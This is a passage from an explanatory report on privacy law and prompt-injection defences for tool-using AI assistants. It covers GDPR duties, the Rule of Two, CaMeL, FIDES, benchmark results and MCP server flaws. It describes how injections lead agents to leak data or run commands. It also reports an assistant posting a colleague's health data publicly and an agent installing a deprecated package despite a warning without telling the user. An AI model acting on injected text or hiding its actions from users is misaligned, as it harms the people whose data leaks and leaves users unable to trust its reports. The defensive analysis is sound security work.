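An employer might try to solve this by defining the assistant's purpose as broadly as "helping staff with their work". The ICO warns that organizations may set purposes too broadly to accommodate open-ended agents. It has not said how specific the purpose must be for an assistant that may receive any request. This is perhaps the most important unsettled point for general-purpose assistants.

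Data minimisation requires personal data to be adequate, relevant and limited to what the purpose requires. This applies to what the assistant reads as well as what it publishes. To explain the delay, the assistant needed at most the fact that Jonas was unavailable until Friday. A calendar tool that returned only free and busy times would have provided this and kept "cardiology" out of the context.

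The GDPR prohibits processing health data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or certain duties under employment law. The manager's approval of a tool call is not Jonas's consent. Employers can rarely rely on an employee's consent anyway, because the employee may not feel free to refuse.

The EU's Court of Justice decided a similar case in 2003, under the GDPR's predecessor. Bodil Lindqvist, who worked for a Swedish parish, had written on her website that a colleague had injured her foot and was working half-time on medical grounds. The court held that this was health data. It would be hard to argue that a named programmer's cardiology appointment is not health data too.

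The law is less clear about conclusions the assistant draws for itself, such as a guess about an illness based on a pharmacy receipt and a cancelled meeting. The ICO identifies the unintended use or inference of such data as a risk. Guo and colleagues used a language model to link each leak in their test to provisions of privacy laws, so their "violation rates" are useful for sorting leaks by subject but have no legal force.

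**Access and erasure.** Jonas may ask his employer for a copy of his personal data and, subject to exceptions, for its deletion. The employer normally has a month to respond. By then, one calendar entry may exist in many places:

| Copy | Who can delete it |
|---|---|
| The calendar entry | Jonas or the employer |
| The stored conversation with the assistant | The manager, the employer or the host's operator |
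| The model provider's logs | The provider |
| The comment on issue 212 | The manager or the repository's administrator |
| Notification emails about the comment | Each recipient |
| Copies made by search engines and archives | Their operators |

If the employer erases the data, it must tell the recipients unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. Because it made the appointment public, it must also take reasonable steps to inform other controllers that Jonas wants their copies removed. It can do this only if it knows where the data went. The ICO expects the complexity of agents to make such rights harder to exercise. A record of each turn's tool calls would help the employer find the copies, but the record would also contain the appointment if it stored full results.

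### Private users and employers

The GDPR does not apply to an individual's purely personal or household activities, so someone who asks an assistant to compare a partner's calendar with their own and suggest an evening for dinner does not have to write a privacy notice. The exemption does not extend to the company that provides the assistant. It still has duties towards the partner, who may have no account with the company and may not know that it holds the calendar.

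In Lindqvist's case, the court held that the exemption doesn't cover publishing personal data to an indefinite number of people on the internet. If a hobby programmer's assistant posts a friend's diagnosis in a public repository, the programmer probably can't rely on the exemption, even though the project is unpaid.

An employer cannot use the exemption. It needs a legal basis for letting the assistant process staff and customer data, must tell those people about it, and must have a contract with each processor. These duties are hard to meet when an employee connects a private assistant account to a work calendar. The employer is still responsible for its calendar but may have no contract with the assistant's provider, and if Jonas made an access request, the employer's reply would omit any copy it didn't know about.

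Private users have fewer legal duties but may create a more complete picture of other people. A personal assistant can combine messages, photographs, appointments and payments that no single employer would hold. The ICO lists this concentration of personal information as a risk. The household exemption predates such assistants, and nobody has settled how well it fits them.

The ICO (2026) promised to monitor agents throughout the year and to work with developers and deployers so that they know what the law requires. It also planned to consult on new guidance about automated decisions. That guidance would matter more to a company whose assistant rejects job applicants than to one whose assistant comments on issues in a code repository.

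### Server location and transfers abroad

The GDPR restricts transfers of personal data outside the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). A company usually needs either an official finding that the destination country protects data adequately or a safeguard such as standard contractual clauses. Before connecting a tool server, the company therefore has to know which organizations will receive the data and in which countries.

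Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* (2026) reports a scan that had found 12,520 reachable MCP services in 56 countries by 28 April 2026, four days after it began. By 6 May the count exceeded 21,000, though the increase probably came more from the scan's progress than from new servers. The scan shows that MCP servers are widely spread, but it doesn't show how many of them handle personal data or whose data it is.

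A hostname, the readable name in a server's address, leads to a machine that accepts connections, but that machine may only be a relay. Many online services use relays close to their users for speed and protection, so a hostname that leads to Frankfurt may belong to a service that processes requests in Virginia. Databases that match network addresses to countries also contain errors.

Knowing where the main server is located is not enough to establish which countries the data reaches. The server may keep backups in another country or send text to a model provider in a third. Support staff abroad may also be able to open the records, and European data-protection authorities treat such remote access as a possible transfer even if the stored copy never moves.

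The organization behind an address can also change, for instance if someone in another country buys one of the expired domains that OX Security found. OX surveyed 15,465 MCP servers in 2026, but its list does not show what happens behind each hostname.

Better evidence comes from the operator's contract, its list of further processors, and its commitments on where it stores data and who can access it. For the customer database in the Thursday example, the sales manager's employer would need this information about both the database company and the outside model's provider. A tool server that runs on the manager's own laptop has no public hostname to look up, but it can still send Jonas's appointment to a model abroad.

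## System designs that limit what a turn can do

The employer's contracts govern what other companies do with Jonas's appointment after they receive it. Software around the model can stop some data from leaving at all, even when the model has followed an injection. The chance that an injection does harm is

P(harm) = P(model follows the injection) × P(harmful call succeeds, if the model follows it)

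Training and filters make the model less likely to follow an injection, but filters often fail once attackers adapt to them. Other designs assume that the model will sometimes obey an attacker, so they restrict the calls it can make. If software blocks every call that could cause a particular harm, the attacker cannot cause that harm, however many times they try.

### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) lists three properties and allows an agent at most two of them within a session:

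- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

A new session starts with an empty context. An agent that needs all three properties in one session should run only under the supervision of a person or some other reliable check.

The rule builds on Willison's lethal trifecta but covers more kinds of harm, because B includes sensitive systems and C includes changes as well as outgoing data. It therefore also applies to an injection that opens someone's windows without stealing data.

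Meta uses an email assistant to illustrate the choices. The assistant could read mail only from trusted senders (B and C), or work in a test environment that contains nothing sensitive (A and C). It could also read all mail but send only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft (A and B). Restricting senders does not keep out all untrusted text, because a trusted colleague can forward a stranger's message. For a programming agent, Meta recommends filtering data by its author.

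In the Thursday example, the assistant had all three properties. The sales manager could have followed the rule by having the assistant draft issue 212 and then posting it personally.

Meta also allows an agent to change configuration during a session. The agent might browse the web without access to private data, then lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) models a similar sequence. An agent reads an untrusted email, gives up its sending tool, then reads a secret. The secret is safe, but an injection can send out any private data the agent held at the start. An assistant that remembers earlier conversations would therefore have to begin such a session with its memory off.

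Meta says the rule does not protect against an agent's mistakes or false information in its reply, and that a design that follows the rule can fail if the user confirms a warning blindly. It publishes no test of the rule. The rule works well as a checklist for deciding which tools to connect, but it treats posting to a private repository and posting to the internet as the same property.

### Six design patterns

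In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025), Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees with current language models. They propose six patterns for narrower agents. All six patterns are meant to prevent text from untrusted sources from triggering harmful actions.

| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
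|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Very little through tool results |
| Plan, then execute | The model commits to a list of calls before it reads outside text | Change the content of a planned call |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get the attacker's own document misclassified |
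| Dual model | One model plans and uses tools, while another without tools reads outside text | Falsify what the reading model returns |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and isolated models | Falsify values that the program uses |
| Context minimization | Software removes the user's prompt before the model handles the results | Act through whatever remains in the context |

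Context minimization deals with injections in the user's own message, which can occur when someone pastes in text from an attacker's website.

A fixed plan protects the choice of actions better than their content. If a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to a manager, the plan contains one calendar lookup and one email to a known address. An injection in the calendar cannot add a recipient, but it can change what the email says. Even a short plan can be dangerous if its tools are broad. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a file assistant that commits to using only search and move commands. An injection could still lead it to find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive.

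These designs reduce usefulness most when each step depends on the result of the previous one. A database assistant that never receives its query results cannot check whether they answer the question, so it cannot correct a poor query. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues discuss such losses for ten applications by reasoning from the designs, but they do not measure how many tasks each design completes.

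### CaMeL and the Thursday meeting

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, published in 2025, combines a program written in advance with an isolated reading model, and adds labels to the data. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe the steps:

1. A planning model receives the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. At this point it has read no outside text.
2. An interpreter, which is conventional software, runs the plan and makes the tool calls.
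3. When the plan needs a fact from outside text, the interpreter gives the text to an isolated model. This model has no tools and returns a value in a set format, such as an email address.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and the people who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy function examines the tool, the arguments and their labels, then allows or denies the call.

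Suppose the sales manager asks for a briefing on Thursday's customer and an issue in the "exports" repository for any fault the customer has reported. A simplified plan might be:

```python
events   = list_events(date="2026-12-03")
customer = isolated_model("Name the customer", events)
record   = find_customer(name=customer)
briefing = isolated_model("Summarize for the meeting", record)
show_user(briefing)
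fault    = isolated_model("Describe the reported fault", record)
create_issue(repository="exports", title=fault)
```

In this example, the repository is public and only the sales team may read customer records. The company's policy permits lookups inside the company, but text may leave the customer database only if everyone with access to the destination is allowed to read it.

| Call | Source of the argument | Decision |
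|---|---|---|
| `list_events` | The manager's request | Allowed |
| `find_customer` | A calendar entry that an outsider may have written | Allowed, because it is an internal lookup |
| `show_user` | The customer record | Allowed, because the manager is on the sales team |
| `create_issue` | The customer record | Refused, because anyone can read the repository |

The interpreter refuses `create_issue` even if the complaint is genuine, because the policy depends on who could read the text. If the repository were private and the record's label included the repository's programmers, the interpreter would allow the same call.

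Suppose the complaint contains an injected instruction to retrieve the manager's calendar. The planning model never reads the complaint, so the injection cannot add a call to the plan. The isolated model reads the complaint, but has no tools and receives only the customer record. It can still return the wrong renewal date, which would then appear in the briefing without breaking any policy.

The original request in the Thursday example asked only for help preparing. A planning model that read only this request would have had no particular reason to include `create_issue`, so the manager would probably have avoided the risk but also lost the benefit of the assistant acting on its own initiative.

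The protection also depends on the exact policy. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) gives a CaMeL-style example in which the isolated model extracts a recipient's address from an untrusted email. The policy requires a trusted subject and body but accepts an untrusted address, so the message is sent. A sample rule from Nikolaou and colleagues forbids direct messages to untrusted recipients and would refuse a very similar call. Either rule can be sensible, depending on the message, since sending "Meeting at 3pm" to a stranger does little damage but sending a customer list could do a great deal.

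### FIDES and hidden variables

Microsoft's FIDES also uses information-flow control, which means labelling data by origin and sensitivity and enforcing in software where each label may go. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give each piece of data a trust label and a set of permitted readers. When a model or tool combines data x and y, the result gets these labels:

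trusted(x, y) = trusted(x) and trusted(y)

readers(x, y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

If the manager and Jonas may read a calendar entry, and the manager and an accountant may read a customer record, only the manager may read a text based on both.

FIDES has two basic policies. The first allows an action with significant consequences only if the decision to take it, and any argument that matters for safety, came from trusted data. The second allows data to be sent out only if every recipient is permitted to read it. Developers can require either or both policies for each tool.

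In an ordinary agent, a single untrusted email makes the whole context untrusted, so the software must block later consequential tool calls. FIDES avoids this by storing the email in a variable. The planning model receives only a name such as `#read_emails_0`, which it can pass to another tool without reading the contents.

In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) say the main difference between CaMeL and FIDES is that a CaMeL plan cannot depend on tool results that arrive later. The FIDES planner keeps choosing calls during the turn and may open a variable if it needs to. Opening an untrusted variable makes the planner's context untrusted and restricts what the planner can do afterwards.

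FIDES can also have an isolated model answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether an email asks for a meeting. The answer is one bit, too little to hold a new instruction, so a policy may let the planner act on it. An attacker can still choose the answer. On Thursday, FIDES could check whether Halden Foods had reported a fault and file an issue only if it had, but an injection could force a false "yes" and cause FIDES to file an unnecessary issue.

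### Attacks blocked and tasks lost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks with GPT-4o. Without policy checks, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With checks, no attack that broke the policies succeeded against either. The totals exclude successes that the researchers considered misjudged by the benchmark or permitted by their policies, including three against FIDES with checks.

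The table gives the percentage of tasks completed when no attack took place.

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Averaged over the four settings, the policy checks that provided the security cut task completion from 84% to 42%, and adding FIDES's hidden variables raised it to 50%. Stronger models recover more of the loss. In the travel tasks, FIDES completed 68% with the reasoning model o1 and 41% with GPT-4o. FIDES is meant to fail some of the remaining tasks, such as banking tasks that tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it.

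The researchers labelled a field untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. A company cannot do this because it does not know which fields attackers will choose. It would have to distrust more data and complete fewer tasks, or risk leaving a field unprotected.

Kolluri and colleagues, also at Microsoft, built a successor, PRUDENTIA. It gives the planning model information about the labels and policies so that the model can look for a permitted route before a call is refused. With o3-mini, PRUDENTIA completed 59.1% of AgentDojo tasks without any human approval, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for an ordinary agent that asked for approval before every consequential call. With o4-mini, PRUDENTIA needed about half as many approvals as FIDES (19.2 against 36.8 over the benchmark) but completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%).

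Kolluri and colleagues argue that earlier studies were unfair to such systems because they compared a protected agent working without help to an unprotected one that could do anything. This is a good argument where the alternative is an approval prompt before every consequential call, but it is weaker against products that already approve most calls automatically.

PRUDENTIA can also ask the user to endorse untrusted data. If an email lists ten things to do, the user endorses the email once instead of approving ten calls. But if the email contains an injection, endorsing it makes the injection trusted too. The study assumes that people would stop malicious calls, but most testers in Anthropic's experiment failed to do so.

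On WASP, a benchmark for agents that use websites, no attack succeeded against PRUDENTIA in 84 test cases. Attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the model and the site. PRUDENTIA needed no approvals and took about as many steps as the ordinary agent. However, the test favors designs of this kind, because the user's tasks were only to post a comment or upvote a post, and neither requires the planner to read untrusted text.

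The results for CaMeL are less consistent. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its task performance on AgentDojo as comparable to that of an undefended agent. *ToolFence* (2026), which promotes a rival system, found a much larger loss when its authors ran CaMeL with Qwen3-max:

| Benchmark | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, CaMeL | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, CaMeL |
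|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (injected tool results) | 66.3% | 43.1% | 21.2% | 0.0% |
| ASB (injected results and poisoned memory) | 71.5% | 45.3% | 40.2% | 10.4% |
| AgentLAB (long sequences of attacks) | 62.4% | 40.1% | 76.3% | 35.2% |
| MCPTox (poisoned tools) | 67.2% | 44.4% | 38.1% | 12.3% |

Model choice may explain part of the disagreement, since CaMeL needs a planner that writes correct programs without seeing the data. CaMeL's guarantee treats tool descriptions as trusted, so the successful attacks on MCPTox do not contradict it, but they do mean that a company using CaMeL still has to vet its tool servers. ToolFence completed 64.3% of AgentDojo tasks with no successful attack, but let through 29.4% of attacks on AgentLAB.

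*ToolFence* also reports that CaMeL takes substantially more computation. The Thursday plan would need four model runs, one to write it and three to extract text, the same number as the original turn. More runs are needed when a plan fails. In the example, the interpreter refuses the last call after the system has completed all four runs, and a new plan would start from the beginning.

CaMeLoT, an extension of CaMeL, tries to catch some failures earlier by mapping the plan's possible execution paths and checking them before any tool runs. If a path breaks a rule, CaMeLoT describes that path to the planning model, which can repair the plan. It can enforce rules about order, such as requiring an approval before a security agent disconnects a computer. Rules that depend on specific values or on who may read the data can't be checked until the plan runs, so in the Thursday example the interpreter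 still wouldn't refuse `create_issue` until the last step. CaMeLoT may also reject some safe plans because it simplifies loops.

### Who writes the policies

Someone has to write every label and policy. The company that deploys the assistant knows which colleagues may see customer complaints, while the developer of the calendar tool knows which fields outsiders can edit. The sales manager probably has neither the time nor the information to write both sets of rules.

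Existing access information can help establish who may read a piece of data. Costa and colleagues treated an email's sender and recipients as its permitted readers, and a repository's settings already show whether it is public. Deciding how far to trust each field is harder, because a customer record may combine a contract date entered by staff with a complaint typed by a stranger.

Doshi and colleagues propose that MCP should require each tool server to declare what its tools can do, how confidential their data is and whether their output is trustworthy. MCP currently offers only limited, optional hints about tools and advises hosts not to trust those hints. Mandatory labels would save companies a lot of work, but a dishonest server could label its own text as trusted. Doshi and colleagues therefore suggest using trusted vendors or requiring someone to certify the labels.

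ToolFence uses a language model to write the permissions for each task. If the user asks to pay $100 to BillPay, the model authorizes one payment of that amount to that recipient. If an injection changes the recipient to Mallory, conventional software compares the names and refuses the call. If the task needs another permission, a separate model can grant it during the turn. The comparison is exact, but the system's safety still depends on both models granting the right permissions.

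Some hosts enforce permissions without tracking where data came from. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes software in which the model proposes actions and the host authorizes and records them. This takes less work than labelling every field, but the paper states that the design provides no formal safety guarantee.

### What the proofs cover

Costa and colleagues prove that their method of tracking labels has a property called explicit secrecy, which means that private data cannot flow directly into anything the attacker can read. The property does not cover what an attacker can infer from which calls the agent makes, their order or their timing. Suppose a plan opens a public issue saying "Please check exports", but only when a customer has complained. The issue contains nothing from the customer record, but its appearance reveals the complaint. The proof also assumes that the labels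 are correct and the tools are trustworthy.

Dongol's definition, relative security, covers some of these indirect leaks. It compares an agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and the same checks but never obeys outside text. The agent is secure if, for any two possible secrets s₁ and s₂,

an attacker can tell s₁ from s₂ using an injection ⇒ the attacker could also tell them apart from the reference agent

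For example, if a user wants an agent to send their calendar to anyone who requests a meeting, an attacker gains nothing by using an injection to get it, because an ordinary request would have worked. If the injection also obtains a password reset code, the agent fails the test, because the reference agent would never send the code.

Dongol proves that a plan is secure in this sense if, when the agent first reads untrusted text, software permanently removes every tool an injection could call. The proof assumes that each injection makes a single call and that the attacker sees the content and order of outgoing messages but not their exact timing. Dongol checked the proofs by computer and applied the definition to 25 small example agents.

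Small changes in the assumptions reverse some of the results. An agent with CaMeL-style labels is secure if the attacker sees only the calls that go through, but it leaks if the attacker can also see refused requests, for instance in an error log, or if the plan branches on a labelled answer. The secure version also refuses the honest reply that the user wanted. As Dongol points out, software that denies every call would also pass the test, so a proof of security has to come with a measure of completed tasks.

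The framework does not cover poisoned tools, harmful actions that leak nothing, or agents whose model chooses each call as it goes. The assistant in the Thursday example chooses its calls this way, so the theorem does not apply to it unless its developers make it plan them in advance.

These proofs don't establish that an answer is correct. An email can instruct the isolated model to return an empty summary, and FIDES will deliver it to the right person. In one AgentDojo task, the user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. GPT-4o classified a large payment as suspicious and changed the password without reading the payment's description. FIDES correctly allowed the change because the amount and date were trusted data, even though a careful person would have read the description too.

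### Simpler measures

Most companies could adopt a few narrower restrictions without labelling their data. These restrictions depend mainly on permissions and network controls that already exist.

**Separate sessions.** The manager could prepare the briefing in a session with the calendar and the customer database, then file the issue in a new session with only the repository. An injection in the complaint would not reach the repository tool unless the manager copied it across. This works only if the new session starts with an empty context. In Dongol's examples, an agent that starts afresh for each email resists the modelled attack, while one that regains its sending tool with an old email still in context leaks data. Shared memory between sessions can cause the same problem. The manager also has to copy some details by hand, which is reasonable for one issue but tedious for fifty.

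Limiting each session to one repository would have prevented the leak in Invariant Labs' GitHub demonstration. A session limited to a private repository usually contains no text from strangers, although imported code and copied bug reports can bring some in. The access token has to enforce the limit, because the model may not follow an instruction to stay within one repository. The limit makes work across several repositories harder, and it offers much less protection if the session also includes a calendar.

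**Read-only database copies.** An assistant that works on a copy cannot damage live records, and the company can leave out tables and columns the assistant does not need. This is safer than read-only access to the full database, which still exposes every table. But the data left in the copy can still leak. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that even a database agent in a closed environment can reveal data through its analyses and charts. A copy made overnight would also lack newer records, such as a complaint that arrived that morning.

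**Allowlists for outgoing traffic.** Blocking all destinations except those on a list stops an assistant from contacting an attacker's server directly. A list of whole domains is weak protection if a listed service forwards requests, as Bing did in the Copilot attacks. Listing exact addresses leaves less room to send data out, and Meta suggests opening only addresses that a trusted source returned. An assistant may still be able to encode data in the order in which it opens permitted links, as Paul showed with Claude. Network rules also don't restrict the content of permitted traffic. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that an assistant that may send email can put sensitive data in a plausible message, so the list has to cover recipients as well as servers, and someone has to keep it up to date.

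**Limits on the number of calls.** Allowing only one outgoing message per turn would prevent an injection from sending hundreds, but the one allowed message may still be the attacker's. In one of Dongol's examples, the injected call sends a reset code, which uses up the limit, and the software then blocks the reply the user wanted. The limit prevents the leak if the agent sends its planned message before it reads any outside text, but the agent can't do this when the message is a reply to that text.

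## Responsibility for faults, records and oversight

Users don't control most of the measures that limit what an assistant can do in a turn. A user can start a separate session, but only the developer of the database's tool server can make the server check its input, and only the employer can decide which servers its staff may connect. When something goes wrong, several parties could usually have prevented it, and each can plausibly blame another.

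### Who can prevent which failure

| Party | Failures it can prevent | Failures outside its control |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol maintainers | Unsafe rules, and flaws in the official SDKs | Careless servers that follow the rules |
| Model developer | Many injections and careless disclosures | The next injection that works |
| Host developer | Uninformative prompts, missing records, programs started without consent | What a tool server does with a call |
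| Tool-server developer | Missing logins, unchecked input, excessive access to the service behind the server | What the model writes into a call |
| Employer | Broad scopes, unreviewed servers, missing backups | Flaws in other companies' code |
| User | Unneeded connections, careless approvals | Anything the host does not display |

The parties can prevent some of the same faults. In the Supabase demonstration, a more resistant model, a read-only default or a narrower role chosen by the app's developer would each have protected the tokens.

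A reasonable way to assign responsibility is to ask who could have prevented the failure with the least effort and who knew enough to do it. These can be different parties. The maintainers of an SDK can protect thousands of products with one change, but only the developer of each product knows whether strangers can reach it. The dispute between OX Security and Anthropic centres on this difference.

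### The dispute over local launching

Many tool servers run on the user's own machine. The host starts them through a mechanism called STDIO, after the standard input and output channels that programs use to exchange text:

1. The host reads a configuration entry that contains a command and its arguments.
2. The SDK has the operating system run that command.
3. The SDK waits for the new program to answer with MCP messages.
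4. If no valid answer arrives, the SDK reports an error, but the command has already run.

In April 2026, OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* called this behaviour a critical flaw at the core of MCP. Anthropic considered it expected, partly because the user has to permit it. According to OX, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Systemic Flaw in MCP Protocol Could Expose 150 Million Downloads*, Anthropic also called the mechanism a secure default and held developers responsible for checking the input.

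Anthropic has a good technical argument. Software generally can't tell whether a program is a tool server without starting it, so the fourth step is an unavoidable part of launching one. On a laptop, the person who writes the configuration could run the same command in a terminal, so MCP gives them no additional authority.

However, a visitor who can configure a public web service's tool servers does gain authority. OX made more than 30 disclosures to affected projects. When that many teams make the same mistake, the SDK's design probably contributed to it. OX's researchers told ITPro that "developers are not security engineers" and cannot each be expected to discover the danger.

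OX's proposed fixes differ a lot in value. One is a list of permitted commands in the SDK, but OX's own findings show a weakness in this approach. The agent framework Upsonic had such a list, and the researchers got around it through the arguments to npx and npm, two common tools for running and installing packages. Many tool servers start through npx, so a useful list would almost have to include it. SecurityWeek's *‘By Design’ Flaw in MCP Could Enable Widespread AI Supply Chain Attacks* describes other proposals, including sandboxing and a "dangerous mode" that developers would have to switch on explicitly. The switch would take little work to add and would warn developers who had not considered the risk, though it would not stop a determined one.

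OX found that a prompt injection in the programming tool Windsurf could lead to commands running on the user's machine without any action by the user, whereas attacks on Cursor, Claude Code and other programming tools needed some user action. Anthropic's reply relied on the user's permission for a file change, so it does not cover Windsurf. The problem is easiest to fix in the host, which can require a person's consent before any new launch command takes effect.

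Anthropic's position therefore describes the mechanism accurately but is a weaker argument for leaving the SDK unchanged. The company later updated its security policy to advise caution with STDIO, but fewer developers see a warning in a policy than one in the function they call.

The maintainers do fix the SDKs when they accept that the fault is theirs. The Hacker News' *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (2026) reports a flaw that let a malicious server redirect the OAuth exchange and steal credentials. Versions 1.30.0 and 2.2.0 fixed it. Users could not have seen the redirection in an approval prompt, and few host developers would have looked for it in code they had not written.

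A host developer can also decline responsibility for a fault and then fix it anyway. Pillar Security found that a malicious remote server could run code on a Windows machine while the programming agent OpenCode was connecting to the server. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Warn OpenCode Quietly Patched Critical RCE Flaw* (2026) reports that Anomaly, which develops OpenCode, considered malicious servers outside its threat model, the set of attacks it commits to resisting. Anomaly released a fix on 28 September without a security advisory or a CVE entry. Vulnerability scanners rely on such entries, so companies running the old version had no automatic warning.

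### Estimated exposure and confirmed compromise

Most headlines about the dispute used OX's largest numbers, which measure very different things.

| OX's figure | What it counts | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| More than 150 million | Downloads | How many installations exist |
| Up to 200,000 | Estimated vulnerable instances | How many are vulnerable in practice |
| More than 7,000 | Publicly accessible servers | Whether strangers can set a launch command |
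| 9 of 11 | Registries that accepted a malicious test entry | Whether users would have installed it |
| 6 | Live services on which OX ran commands | Whether anyone else had done so |

The six live services are the strongest evidence, because OX showed that the attack worked on real companies' systems. The 7,000 servers are weaker evidence than they look, because a server that strangers can reach is exposed to this flaw only if they can also influence the command that some host runs. None of the five figures counts thefts by criminals.

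OX's list of CVE entries has ten rows. It marks three products as patched, six as "reported" and one as having received a warning. Two rows carry the same CVE number, presumably by mistake. SecurityWeek stated that more than ten high and critical vulnerabilities were patched, which is more than OX's own list shows.

Other counts of exposed servers need similar care. Censys' scan counted reachable MCP services, but a service that customers use over the internet is normally reachable. Backslash Security analysed 7,000 servers in June 2025 and found hundreds open to anyone on the same local network, Infosecurity Magazine reports. About 70, or 1%, had severe flaws such as unchecked input or excessive permissions.

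### Old flaws in database servers

Akamai used an automated tool to examine about 300 official tool servers and published flaws in three, all of which connect assistants to databases.

| Tool server | Weakness | Developer's response |
|---|---|---|
| Apache Doris | It checked the query but not the database name, which it placed in front of the query | Patched 33 days after Akamai's report |
| Apache Pinot, by StarTree | It required no login over the network and checked only how a query began | Added an optional login after 14 days |
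| Alibaba RDS | It required no login for a tool that describes the database's tables | Declined to fix it after 8 days |

The Doris flaw is a SQL injection of the kind that parameterized queries normally prevent. However, a placeholder can hold a value such as a customer's name but usually can't hold a database name, so a developer has to check database names another way, for instance against a list of existing databases. The Doris server had a component for assigning clearance levels and validating queries, but it did not check the one parameter that contained the flaw.

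Akamai gives the Pinot flaws the maximum severity score of 10.0 and notes that the weak query check is still in the code. Turning on the login makes the check harder to reach. Akamai reported Alibaba's refusal to the CERT Coordination Center, which helps researchers and vendors coordinate disclosures.

Akamai calls the three servers representative of a broader problem. Three in 300 is 1%, which does not show that most official servers are unsafe. But an automated review misses some problems, so the true share is probably higher.

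### Server-side request forgery

In server-side request forgery, an attacker gets a server to send a request to an address the attacker chooses. The server may be able to reach internal systems that the attacker cannot. A tool that fetches documents for an assistant is an obvious target for this attack, because it takes an address from the model and requests it from inside the company's network.

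Stanciuc (2026), in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*, reports that five organizations fixed this flaw after the independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin contacted them. They were Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital directorate and the Indonesian city of Tangerang. Google's case is the best documented because a public advisory credits Mohiuddin. Versions 0.3.0 to 1.4.0 of its MCP Toolbox for Databases did not check which network addresses requests went to. Google added lists of allowed and blocked addresses and a guard against DNS rebinding, in which a domain name leads to a harmless address during the check and to an internal one afterwards.

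Mohiuddin gives the details of JPMorgan's case. The bank's documentation server had two tools that fetched content. One checked the address against a list of permitted sites, but the other fetched any address the caller supplied. JPMorgan had adapted the server from an Amazon project that never fetched caller-supplied addresses, so the adaptation introduced the flaw.

In May, Mohiuddin had predicted that if the cause was structural, teams with no shared code or owner would all make this mistake. The five cases fit his prediction, but there is a simpler possible explanation for them. Request forgery was common in web software long before MCP, so a researcher who looks for it in enough servers will find it in unrelated ones. A comparison of tool servers with ordinary web services that fetch addresses would provide stronger evidence. Mohiuddin also says that five US federal tool servers have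 unresolved findings.

### What is new when the bug is old

An assistant can let more people exploit an existing flaw. Suppose a database server on a company's internal network requires no login. The company may assume that only staff can send it requests, but an injection in a stranger's customer complaint could lead a manager's assistant to send a harmful request from inside the network. The missing login may therefore expose the database to anyone who can write to a member of staff with such an assistant.

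Tool developers also have to decide which addresses and queries to allow. They can't reject all risky input, because choosing an address or a query is often what the tool is for.

The old remedies still work, however, and they can be complete in a way that no known defence inside the model is. Once the Doris server rejects every unknown database name, no wording of a complaint can get one accepted. Responsibility is clearest in these cases, because the tool-server developer knows the database and controls the check. Neither the user nor the model's developer could have fixed the fault.

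### Servers that nobody repairs

Some servers no longer have a developer who will fix faults. Anthropic released several reference servers as examples, and the maintainers archived many of them in May 2025. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (2026) reports that programming agents keep installing them. Glow Labs, a security research group, reviewed only sessions in which an agent had installed or suggested a deprecated server. In 98% of these, the agent had apparently taken the server's name from the model's training data. The review therefore does not show how often agents install or suggest deprecated servers overall.

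Glow found four serious flaws in these servers. In the worst, an injection could make a browser-control tool start any program on the machine, although the user had approved only web browsing. The maintainers replied that the server was archived and would get no fix. Glow has not seen anyone exploit the flaw, but npm users have downloaded the deprecated packages more than 17.3 million times since July 2025.

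Nadav Claude Cohen, a researcher at Glow, identifies four parties that could act. Host developers could refuse deprecated servers, but every host would have to do so. Model developers could update what their models know, at great expense. The packages' owners could fix the flaws, which is the only remedy that protects people who keep using them. Security companies could check each installation before it runs, an option that suits Glow. In one session, the agent looked up the package, received the deprecation notice, installed the package anyway and didn't tell the user. A host should therefore use software to block deprecated servers instead of relying on the model to notice them.

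### What a useful record contains

After an incident, an investigator has to establish which call did the damage and why the model made it. For issue 212, a useful record might look like this:

```json
{
  "time": "2026-12-01T14:07:31Z",
  "turn": "5521",
  "user": "sales-manager",
  "agent": "office-assistant, version 4.2",
  "token": "grant 77, scope issues:write",
  "tool": "create_issue",
  "arguments": {
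    "repository": "exports",
    "title": "Export fails above 10,000 rows (Halden Foods)"
  },
  "model_had_read": [
    "user's message",
    "calendar entry",
    "customer C-1187, including complaint by outsider"
  ],
  "approval": "standing permission",
  "result": "issue 212 created"
}
```

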